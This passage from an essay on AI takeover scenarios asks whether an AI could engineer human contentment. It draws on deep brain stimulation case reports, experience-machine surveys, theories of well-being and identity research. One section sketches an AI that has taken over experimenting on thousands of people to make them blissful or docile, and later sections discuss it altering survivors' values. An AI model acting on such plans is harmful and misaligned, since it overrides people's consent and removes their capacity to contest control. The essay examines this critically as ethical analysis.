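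Her point is good about how a person feels now, but weaker about how he will feel after a month at 4 volts, because the man had experienced that setting only during a short test. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes another patient, a 28-year-old man who became abnormally elated and preoccupied with sex, especially at 3 volts and above. Both problems subsided when his doctors lowered the setting to 1 volt.

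Electrodes in this area can also make people smile, as Bostrom imagined. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a woman who felt euphoric and smiled on the side of her face opposite the electrode while surgeons tested it. In four patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the immediate effects of stimulating a nearby area, including changes in mood, were temporary or wore off within six months. The patients who had smiled and laughed most during testing tended to have fewer symptoms 15 months later, so the pleasant reaction may have been a useful sign even though it didn't last.

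### Relief from depression

The neurologist Helen Mayberg rejects the idea that her job is to make patients happy. She and the surgeon Andres Lozano stimulate area 25, a small part of the cortex that she had found to be overactive in depressed people. Their first patient, a former nurse whom no other treatment had helped, had her operation in May 2003. Stimulation through the lowest contact on the electrode had no effect, even at 9 volts. When the team applied 6 volts through the next contact, half a millimetre higher, she felt a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling disappeared when they switched off the current.

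Patients who had this reaction often improved over the following months, but Mayberg says the lasting effect had nothing to do with euphoria. She describes it as bringing people from minus ten to zero and leaving the rest to them. One patient, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited for the device to make her feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to tell her that it wouldn't.

Mayberg doubts that stimulating the reward system directly would help patients much, and expects that they would demand more and more current. Schlaepfer, whose group treats depression this way, disagrees. He regards the inability to feel pleasure as the central symptom of depression. He told Frank that his group had never seen hypomania, a mild form of mania, in patients stimulated at its chosen site, and that the worst effect of too much current was a tingling like that from too much coffee. Neither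 claims to have given anyone lasting bliss, though Schlaepfer's patients may start to enjoy things again.

The evidence for psychiatric uses is still thin. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covers work on schizophrenia, the illness Heath tried to treat in the 1950s. It finds some promise in a small set of case reports, case series and one pilot trial that randomly assigned patients to receive stimulation first or later. Doctors have not yet agreed on where in the brain to put the electrode.

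### Choosing between mania and immobility

A Dutch case shows how hard it can be to change one thing in a brain without changing another. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons put electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and his doctors judged him unable to make his own decisions. A mood-stabilising drug did not help.

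When the doctors changed the settings, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but he could no longer leave his bed. No setting in between kept him both mentally well and mobile. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but hardly able to move, or on a closed psychiatric ward, where he would be manic but able to move reasonably well.

The doctors asked the patient while the stimulation was off, because he was competent to decide then. He chose to have the stimulation, even though it made him manic, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

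This was close to Carroll and colleagues' initial standard, since the man's preferences before the change determined what happened. But he had already been manic, so unlike the person in Armstrong's heroin example, he knew something about what he was choosing. He accepted the mania to get a better body, so he may not have thought it was a good way to live. His choice does show that a clear-headed person may agree to lose his own judgement if the alternative is bad enough.

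Mania is still a known problem after this operation, and Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues recorded a case on video in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024). But changes as drastic as these seem to be uncommon. *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation* (UCSF Decision Lab, 2018) discusses a review of the fear that the treatment changes people's personalities, which found little robust evidence for it among more than 1,500 papers. This is reassuring about careful treatment, in which doctors turn the current down when a patient starts to seem unlike himself, but it tells us less about what would happen if someone wanted to change patients and had no reason to turn it down.

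### What a more capable operator could do

The medical cases support one assumption behind the scenarios, that mood, drive and judgement can change separately. The German's mood rose, but his judgement was good enough to negotiate over it. The woman with the thalamic electrode was driven to press a button that she sometimes begged others to take away. The Dutchman lost his judgement but kept his mobility. Another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with her stimulation although her symptoms had not improved, which is a small, voluntary version of engineered contentment. In *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) similarly distinguish between changing a patient's desires, her self-control and her emotions as ways that stimulation might help her to eat, and they argue that each would affect her autonomy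 differently.

The separation is seldom clean, though, and the pleasant effects tend to fade or come with unwanted ones. No case shows a person who stayed blissful for years with their abilities intact. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that a human brain cannot sustain bliss. Moods may have evolved to respond to changes in a person's circumstances, and a brain that never responded might stop working properly in other ways.

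But today's failures come partly from crude tools and sensible restraint. An electrode more than a millimetre across sends current into many cells that do different jobs, so a doctor can't stimulate the ones involved in pleasure without disturbing the rest. Doctors also see few patients, may not experiment on them freely, and stop when something looks wrong. An AI that had taken over would face none of these restrictions. It could try thousands of settings on thousands of people, and combine electrodes with drugs or genetic changes. If people became tolerant to one treatment, it could look for the cause and alter that too. Adaptive stimulators already make simple adjustments of this kind, changing their own settings in response to brain activity. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, about 30 per cent of the researchers interviewed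 raised possible effects on personality and identity, and one worried that somebody might manipulate a patient's personality "either inadvertently or maliciously".

An AI might also not face the constraint that limits doctors, who want a patient to be able to work, look after his children and manage his money. A rat that keeps pressing the lever starves because nobody feeds it. If machines fed and washed people, an AI that cared only about how people felt could ignore the loss of every other ability, which would give it far more ways to make them feel good.

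These cases don't show that permanent bliss is possible, and the brain might have limits that no tool could remove. But Freeman could make patients docile in minutes with an instrument like an ice pick, and an AI that only wanted people to be calm would not need to know much more about the brain than he did.

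## Whether an engineered life is good for the person who lives it

Suppose an AI solved every problem the doctors had with electrodes and could keep people feeling wonderful for life. Whether this would be good for them is a question about well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. Well-being differs from moral worth, since a selfish person's life can go very well for them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count. Desire theorists think a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

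These groups disagree about people altered into contentment. The standard objection to hedonism is a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, and one by Parfit raises a problem for desire theories.

### Nozick's machine and a pill

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine neuropsychologists who could give them any experience they liked by stimulating their brains. A customer would choose her next two years of experiences from a library, then float in a tank while she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She would not know she was in the tank. Anyone else could plug in too, so she would not need to stay out to look after them. Nozick expected people to refuse. If they do, he argued, something must matter to them besides how life feels from the inside.

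Nozick suggested that people want to write a novel, not just have the experience of writing it, and that they want to be a certain kind of person. Somebody who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind nor witty. People may also want contact with something deeper than a world that people have made.

The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) objects that the argument is circular because it moves from what people want to what is good for them. Nozick had already denied this in his 1989 version of the argument, where he wrote that people desire contact with reality because it matters, and that it matters whether or not they desire it. This avoids the circularity, but a hedonist can reply that Nozick is now asserting the conclusion that the machine was supposed to support.

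A person altered into contentment need not be deceived, unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine. His "transformation machine" is a closer comparison. It turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, provided they remain themselves. Nozick thought that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, and he concluded that something must matter besides experiences and character.

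The 1989 version ends with an idea that applies better to the altered survivor. Nozick wrote that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". A mother's joy is fitting when her daughter recovers from an illness. If an implant produced the same joy at the daughter's funeral, the mother might be right about all the facts and still respond to them wrongly.

In 2018 the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with an "experience pill". Someone who takes it feels far better but still sees the world as it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares the pill's effects to those of amphetamines or cocaine, and argues that it changes the choice from one between pleasure and reality to one between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. Philosophy Now's *The Experience Machine and Psychiatric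 Drugs* suggests that some prescribed medicines already work a little like the pill.

A person on the pill can still write a novel and is still in contact with the world, so two of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine have little force against the pill. That leaves his concern about what sort of person she has become.

### What people say they would choose

Nozick did not survey anyone about his experience machine, but Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, put the original offer to 79 first-year students. Of these, 66 preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2014).

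Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in 2010. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a program, and to say whether they would want to be unplugged. He told a third of them nothing about their life outside the program, another third that outside it they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the rest that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

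Weijers then looked for a version that favoured neither staying nor leaving. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now settle in one or the other. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made both his possible lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested the effect of personal relationships by telling some participants that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own.

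| Survey | People asked | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | 79 students | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Already connected, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Already connected, really a prisoner | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Already connected, really a rich artist | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | 77 students | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
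| Cosker-Rowland | 81 online participants | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
| Weijers (2018) | 140 Americans | A place in a personal machine | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | 101 Americans | The same, with family and friends in theirs | 68% |

Many of these groups are small, and the wording differs between surveys, so a gap of a few points means little. The larger gaps matter for Nozick's argument. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the argument in steps. Life in the machine would feel much better, yet most people prefer reality even when told to ignore their duties to others. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself. To reach a conclusion about well-being, Nozick's supporters add that the best explanation of why reality matters to people is that it is good for them.

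People may instead refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The same bias may lead those who imagine already being in the machine to stay. Weijers found that it accounted for only part of the shift in people's answers. Removing distractions from Nozick's story raised the share choosing the machine by 16 points, asking about a stranger added another 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between the machine and reality added 12 more.

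The bias can't explain everything in De Brigard's results either. All three of his groups were asked to imagine the same status quo, but people told they were prisoners in real life were far more likely to stay than people told they were millionaires. Cosker-Rowland infers that many people value both pleasure and reality, and give pleasure more weight. Half the group told nothing about their real life also chose to leave, which is a lot of people if the bias is strong.

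Some apparent bias may be loyalty. Jason Kawall pointed out in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being* that most people would also refuse a happier life in the real world if it meant never seeing their home, family and friends again. Weijers's 2018 surveys support him, since acceptance rose by 26 points when the friends were already gone in the scenario. Wanting to stay with particular people isn't an error of reasoning, and an AI could remove that desire from survivors.

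In Cosker-Rowland's study, 73 of 81 people chose reality over the machine when pleasure was equal. This supports Nozick less than it seems to, because even someone who is nearly sure that hedonism is true should choose reality if doing so loses no pleasure. Suppose each life contains 100 units of pleasure, and a woman gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that reality is worth another 10. Reality then has an expected value of 100.1, against 100 for the machine. However, most participants said they chose reality because it mattered in itself, and only one of the 73 would have ticked a box for "no difference".

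Philosophers do not seem to be better judges. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Löhr reports evidence that they are not immune to such biases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia's account of his study, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or ignored some condition of the story, compared with 39 per cent of other people. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard restates his own case and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

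The results for the pill are the most encouraging for an AI that aims to make people happy. Hindriks and Douven found that 29 per cent of participants would accept the experience machine, 53 per cent would take the experience pill, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their abilities rather than their feelings. The least encouraging result comes from Kelly Inglis's 2021 study, in which only 5.3 per cent thought it would be a good future if a machine gave everyone on Earth pure pleasure with no simulated world.

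The people in these surveys could refuse, a choice an AI need not offer. Status quo bias would also affect altered survivors. If somebody rescued a contented survivor and offered to restore her old brain, she might refuse for the same reason that students refuse Nozick's experience machine. Her refusal would be weak evidence that her life was good, even if the AI had left her judgement unaltered.

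### Parfit's addictive drug

Desire theory, hedonism's main rival, seems to avoid these problems, because most people want a real life and the experience machine would frustrate that desire. But it has a problem of its own. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines giving someone an addictive drug and an ample supply of it, so that they wake each morning with a strong desire that is always satisfied. Versions of the theory that add up satisfied desires imply that this makes the person's life better, which is hard to believe.

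He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful unless it goes unsatisfied for an hour, when it becomes very painful. He will give you all the doses you need for the rest of your life. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend your days as you do now.

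Almost nobody would want this. But if well-being is the sum of a person's satisfied desires, each counted by its strength, the drug makes your life much better. If the desires you satisfy on an ordinary day add up to 100, and the morning craving has a strength of 50, the drug raises every day's total to 150. The Philosopher uses the example of an ordinary addict's wish to get high. That is a less exact test of the theory, because real drugs also bring pleasure and do harm, while Parfit's case involves only a desire and its satisfaction.

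His own suggestion was to count only global preferences, which concern a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. You might want the dose each morning but prefer not to be an addict, and the second preference is the global one. This would protect the man in Armstrong's heroin example as long as he still wished he weren't hooked. It wouldn't protect a survivor whose AI had edited her view of her life as well as her cravings, because her global preference would be to go on exactly as she is, and that preference would be satisfied.

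Christoph Fehige proposed a different repair in the 1990s, which he called antifrustrationism. On this view, a frustrated desire makes a life worse, but creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves the person no better off than if they had never had it. Parfit's drug would then do you no good. But a person with no desires would also be as well off as a person with a thousand satisfied desires. An AI that accepted Fehige's principle could deal with unhappiness by removing people's desires, and would have little reason to stop before they had none.

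A desire theorist could appeal instead to the person's extrapolated volition, which excludes the effects of ignorance. But the extrapolation has to start from somebody's values. If the AI starts from the altered woman's values, learning more may only give her more ways to be pleased with her situation.

### The survivor under three theories

The answers also depend on which alteration the AI makes. The table applies a simple version of each theory to four survivors, assuming that machines keep them all alive and healthy.

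| Survivor | Hedonism | Satisfaction of present desires | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful and inactive | Excellent | Excellent, if she wants nothing else | Poor |
| Placid, with friends and work | Fair | Good | Fair to good |
| Active, and devoted to the AI | As good as it feels | Excellent | Mixed |
| Craves stimulation but seldom enjoys it | Poor | Good, while supplies last | Poor |

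A hedonist will doubt that anything has gone wrong for the blissful woman. She is never bored, lonely or sorry, nobody can point to a moment that is bad for her, and only outsiders see a loss. The hedonist can add that people's respect for effort and achievement may have evolved because it helped their ancestors to reproduce. That origin would give them no reason to think that what they respect is good for them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suspect that people rate a real life above a simulated one partly because a real life does more for others, which would be a moral judgement rather than one about the person's well-being.

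The hedonist's defence works best for somebody whose life had been miserable, and is less convincing for a happy and busy person, who gives up her projects and the people she loves for a stronger version of a feeling she already had. Nozick thought that people would not want the moments of greatest happiness to fill their lives, because other feelings are valuable too. He also wrote that nobody would plug into "an anesthetizing machine", so he did think experience mattered.

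The desire theorist's best defence is that the person should be the authority on her own good. As with the standards that Carroll and colleagues compared, this favours the altered life only if we count her present desires rather than her earlier ones. Before the change she wanted to raise her children herself and to keep her own opinions until she died, and the AI prevented both.

The same problem arises in dementia. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman he called Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture every day and seemed to be one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that if Margo had asked, while competent, not to be kept alive in that state, doctors should respect her request. He distinguished experiential interests, such as having pleasant days, from critical interests, which concern what a person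 thinks makes a life good. Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, answered that Margo no longer had those earlier concerns and could be helped or harmed only as she now was. If Dworkin is right, a contented survivor's life may be going badly in a way she can no longer notice.

An objective-list theorist has the easiest time condemning the blissful and inactive life, because it contains no knowledge, friendship or achievement. It is harder to say who decides what is on the list. An AI that wants everybody smiling, or numerate, or quiet is in effect following a bad objective list. The American philosopher Peter Railton made a related complaint in 1986, arguing that something cannot be good for a person if it does not appeal to him at all. If an altered man finds friendship tedious, it is not clear what he gains from having friends forced on him.

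The best answer is that his indifference is part of the damage. A man with severe depression may also find his friends tedious, but nobody concludes that friendship has stopped being good for him. Treatment would let him enjoy it again. Parfit suggested that each theory might be half right, so that the best life consists of worthwhile things that the person also strongly wants. On that view, an AI that makes people want trivial things has met only the second condition. The placid survivor with friends and work still meets both to a large degree, and her life could be better than many people's lives today.

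### Satisfaction in bad conditions

Social scientists have long had to decide how to interpret people who say they are content with very little. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster gave the problem its usual form in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He described adaptive preferences as the result of a process the person is not aware of, and contrasted them with deliberate character planning, as when someone trains himself to enjoy the simple life he has chosen. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if that society had shaped those wants.

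In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although women in that society generally had worse access to food and care. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that people in lasting deprivation may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and that a measure based on their feelings would hide how badly off they were.

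The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. By her account, they had felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to compare it with other people's. She drew up a list of capabilities, such as bodily health, education and control over one's surroundings, that she thought every government should secure for everyone. She wanted people to have these options whether or not they used them.

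Her critics think this approach can insult the people it is supposed to help. The philosopher Uma Narayan discussed women of a Sufi community in Delhi who lived in seclusion. Some disliked the veil and the limits on their education and movement, but they also valued the standing that seclusion gave them, and could explain the bargain they had made. Treating them as dupes would miss this. Elizabeth Barnes makes a similar point about disability. Many disabled people report good lives, and a doctor who puts this down to adaptation can dismiss any report that conflicts with the doctor's own view. In a 1999 study of 153 Americans with serious disabilities, about 54 per cent rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

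It is insulting to discount what somebody says about her life merely because the listener would hate to live that way. A fairer test is whether she would have answered differently if her life had been worse. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people with good lives say they are content, and 30 out of 100 people with bad lives say so too. Hearing it from one of them then triples the odds that her life is good. If an AI has altered everybody so that all 100 in each group say it, hearing it leaves the odds unchanged.

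Narayan's women and Barnes's disabled people pass this test. They complain about some things and not others, disagree among themselves, and change their minds when their circumstances change. People whom an AI had altered lightly might pass too, and others would then owe them the same respect. A population that praised every detail of its life equally would fail. Its members' lives might still be good, but somebody would have to find that out in another way.

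### The same change, chosen and imposed

Some people think humanity should alter human beings to make them happier. The British philosopher David Pearce argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that biotechnology could and should abolish suffering in all sentient life. He proposes what he calls gradients of bliss, in which people still feel better or worse as things go well or badly, but within a much higher range. If today's feelings run from −10 to 10, he imagines descendants whose feelings run from 70 to 100.

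This design answers several of the objections to engineered contentment. People in Pearce's future would still have a reason to leave a bad job or mend a quarrel, because doing so would take them from 70 to 90. They could keep their projects, friends and curiosity. People's natural levels of happiness already differ, partly for genetic reasons. In 2019 geneticists described Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher with two unusual mutations, who felt almost no pain and very little anxiety. She lived an ordinary life and did not realise she was different until her sixties, though she often burned herself without noticing.

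The fitting-response objection still applies in a weaker form. At her daughter's funeral, Pearce's mother would feel 70, which is worse than her usual day but far better than anything people now feel. She would be responding to the loss, but one might doubt that what she felt was grief. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test (2006) challenges this doubt. They ask whether lowering people's happiness would be good if raising it would be bad. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level, which evolution set for other purposes, happens to be about right. One possible explanation is that many other things people value have developed around that level. This argument has some force against sudden changes but less against gradual ones.

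Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) imagines a similar change that nobody asked for. A human spaceship meets two alien species. One eats most of its conscious children and considers this supremely good, which appals the crew. The other, which the humans call the Superhappies, is nearly as appalled by humanity, because humans let their children feel pain. The Superhappies, who are kind and far more powerful, propose a compromise in which each species changes. Humans would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and would acquire a taste for eating babies that are not yet conscious.

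In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, humanity submits. In the other, the crew destroys a star system with 15 billion people in it to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity. The taste for eating babies makes the bargain repellent. Without it, the aliens would remove much the same suffering as Pearce's plan would, and leave people intelligent and sociable. The main difference is that Pearce's adults choose the change.

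Consent matters in that comparison partly because it provides evidence. If a woman who knows her own values agrees to an alteration, there is some reason to think it suits her, and the Superhappies have no such reason. Consent also limits mistakes, since some people will refuse, and everybody can then see how the two groups get on. But suppose that two sisters end up with identical brains and equally pleasant lives, and that only one of them agreed to the change. A hedonist must say that they are equally well off, but most people would think that the sister who had not agreed had been wronged. Similarly, a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and whose doctors give it to him while he is unconscious, may be better off and still have a serious complaint.

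If that is right, consent matters mainly to whether an AI has wronged people, and only indirectly to whether their lives are good. A desire theorist who counts past desires would disagree, because the unwilling sister also had a wish about something central to her life, and it was frustrated. An objective-list theorist might disagree too, if their list includes shaping one's own life.

Consent also doesn't settle the question for children. Pearce expects much of the change to come through parents choosing their children's genes, which no child agrees to, but children don't agree to ordinary genes either, including those that make depression likely. The Superhappies could likewise argue that human children never agreed to feel pain, and the crew uses almost this reasoning about the children of the other aliens. But as with teachers, there are many parents and they make different choices, while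 an AI could make one choice for everyone.

### Contented and dominated

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the quality of people's lives under a powerful AI is the wrong thing to focus on. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that people might be lucky enough to be kept as pets. Sparrow argues that they would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

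He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On this theory, a person is unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in her choices arbitrarily, without having to take account of her interests and opinions, even if they never use it. The more familiar view counts her as free if nobody stops her from doing what she wants. For Pettit, a slave whose master is too fond of her to give orders is still unfree. Interference is compatible with freedom only if the people affected can contest it effectively. Citizens of a good republic can do this, as a last resort by overthrowing the government, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

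Sparrow argues that even if an AI were guaranteed to be friendly, people would still depend on its wishes as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. An AI that could never want to harm them would be different, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and locking in its motives would also lock in any mistakes in them. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People living under an AI would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs please their owners to get fed.

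Altered survivors would pass that test, because they would feel neither fear nor any need to flatter. Pettit assumes that people can usually tell when somebody dominates them, but the alteration would remove that ability, so the survivors' feelings are a poor guide to whether they are free. Sparrow's argument matters most for people whom the AI has left alone, because the AI has already used its power on the altered, and an ordinary view of freedom is enough to condemn that.

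A serious objection to Pettit's standard is that it is too strict. Thomas Simpson, a British philosopher, argued in 2017 that any group of citizens strong enough to keep a government in check could also band together against any one of its own members. If the mere capacity to interfere destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free. A republican can reply that the citizens would have to organise first, while an AI that had taken over could act at once and alone. But this reply makes domination a matter of degree, so an AI whose good behaviour was as reliable as the laws of physics might dominate people very little.

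Someone can also accept all of Sparrow's claims about freedom and deny that they settle how well people's lives are going. Small children depend entirely on their parents' goodwill, and many of them have very good lives. This dependence is acceptable partly because the parents are supposed to be raising someone who will one day be able to defy them, whereas an AI that kept people docile would not have that aim.

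## Whether the altered are the same people, and whether humanity has survived

If an AI alters a woman so thoroughly that she stops existing and somebody else wakes up in her body, her life has ended, so it has not become better or worse. Families of people with dementia sometimes talk in similar terms. *Navigating dementia care* found that care partners in Lima repeatedly said their relative had become a different person. One described a husband who had always been loving and respectful and who then "changed completely".

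### Illnesses that change character

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols studied which changes lead relatives to feel this way. They recruited 248 people through online support groups. Three quarters were the patient's spouse or partner, and four in five saw the patient every day.

The patients had one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia (76 patients) often makes people dishonest, tactless and less able to feel for others. Alzheimer's disease (114 patients) is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS (58 patients), mainly takes away control of the muscles, so it served as a comparison. The relatives rated the patient's symptoms and answered questions about whether the patient still seemed like the same person. The table gives their average answers.

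| Question | Scale | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? | 1 to 5 | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient the same person underneath? | 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? | 0 to 100 | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? | 1 to 4 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How far has the illness impaired daily life? | 1 to 5 | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

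All three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so severity does not explain the differences in the other rows. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia felt the greatest loss, but when asked whether the patient was still the same person underneath, their average answer was in the middle of the scale, so they did not generally think the patient had gone.

The relatives also rated how much 64 character traits had changed since the illness began. Strohminger and Nichols compared the 15 traits that people most associate with morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, with the 15 they least associate with it, such as curiosity, humour and energy. With other factors held constant, relatives rated a patient's identity as changed by 0.73 of a standard deviation more, on average, for each additional standard deviation of change in moral traits. Loss of language had a small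 effect, at 0.15. Memory loss, depression, changes in the traits least associated with morality and the length of the illness had no measurable effect.

The finding about memory is weaker than it sounds. Among the Alzheimer's patients, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, about half that of moral change, and the sample was too small to distinguish it reliably from zero. The same relatives rated both the traits and the identity, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband might have remembered him as kinder than he was. But a separate study of spouses, *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*, also found that neither memory problems nor depression was correlated with how continuous the marriage felt.

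Strohminger and Nichols had already found the same pattern with imaginary cases. In *The essential moral self* (2014), 148 Americans read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident, and rated whether he was still Jim from 1 (certainly) to 7 (certainly not), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience, the only change that took the average past neutral. Feldman and Wong report in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (2025) that they successfully repeated the 2014 work.

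By these standards, bliss alone would probably not make a woman seem like a different person to her family, since mood counted for little. They would be more likely to feel they had lost her if the bliss made her stop caring about them. The results are less clear for a docile man. The curiosity, energy and taste for adventure he would lose were among the traits that made no difference. But when Strohminger and Nichols analysed frontotemporal dementia separately, apathy went together with antisocial behaviour and reduced empathy, and these symptoms together strongly predicted the feeling that the patient had changed. A woman who cared more about the AI than about her children would seem the most changed of the three.

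### Changes for the better

Diseases of this kind mostly change people for the worse, so studies of patients can't separate the effect of a change's size from the effect of its direction. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, separated the two using the story of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848 and whose friends said he was "no longer Gage". Historians dispute how much Gage really changed, but the experiment used only the story. Half of 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel, and the other half about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They then rated the case from 1 (one man had changed) to 7 (the original man had died and a different one now existed). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

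The difference is modest, and both groups leaned towards thinking he was the same man, but it suggests that people who approve of a change are more willing to say the person has survived it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, similarly found that people see morally good changes as closer to someone's true self than bad ones. Lee and Feldman confirmed this in 2025, though in one version of the test the effect was only about half as large.

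Altered survivors and unaltered observers would find it hard to agree on whether the survivors were still the same people. Survivors who had come to love the AI would approve of the change and probably feel that they had become more truly themselves. An outsider horrified by the change would be inclined to say that the original people were gone.

The same bias affects whether people accept someone's decisions. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia described a research volunteer called John who could have his data destroyed at any time. After a brain injury and a transplant, the patient has the opposite character and asks for John's data to be destroyed. Participants were more willing to agree if he had become kind (2.77 on the same scale) than if he had become cruel (3.80). People might accept a contented survivor's decisions as her own because they liked what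 she had become.

Tobia sees two ways to interpret such results. If the direction of a change is irrelevant to identity, it still influences people's reactions to stories like Gage's, so those reactions are poor evidence about who survives. If direction does matter, it remains to be explained why the cruel Gage would still seem to be his parents' son and to owe his old taxes.

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that this whole line of research confuses identity with similarity. When a mother says that her son came back from the army a different person, she means that the same man has changed a great deal. Another experiment by Strohminger and Nichols gives this objection some support. Participants imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated the result from 0 (the same person) to 100 (completely different). Removing empathy scored 64, but curing psychopathy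 scored 74. Tobia's result suggests that people would have rated the cure lower if they had been judging who survives.

*The moral self and moral duties* replies that similarity can't explain all the findings, but concedes that its experiment could not fully separate similarity from identity. Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, suggests that people have two senses of "the same person", so the cruel Gage could be the same man in one sense but not the other. If so, the experiments are a good guide to how altered people would seem to their families, but they do not settle whether anyone has died.

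### Whether the same person survives

Many philosophers since John Locke have held that a person survives as long as her mind does. Parfit's version, in *Reasons and Persons*, starts with direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief or desire. A person is strongly connected to herself the next day if she has at least half as many of these connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was six, but she is continuous with that girl if the chain between them is unbroken.

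On this view, whether a person survives an alteration can depend on its speed. Suppose an AI wants to leave a woman with only 22 per cent of her present memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. If it removes the rest in one night, she wakes with far fewer than half the usual connections, and the chain breaks. If it removes 3 per cent of what is left each year, about 22 per cent also remains after 50 years (0.97^50), but each day is strongly connected to the next, so the chain holds. Two women could therefore end up with the same remnants of their old selves, though only the one altered slowly would have survived.

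Parfit would not find this difference important, because he thought identity was not what mattered. His main argument uses a spectrum of imaginary operations. At one end, surgeons replace a few of your cells and change a few of your memories, and you clearly survive. At the other end, they destroy your body and build a copy of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30, with none of your cells or memories, and you clearly don't. Each operation in between replaces slightly more of you than the one before. If you either survive or die in every case, a few extra cells and memories must make the difference between life and death somewhere in the series. Parfit found this very hard to believe. He concluded that in the middle cases we could know exactly what remained of you, and there would be no further fact about whether the resulting person was you.

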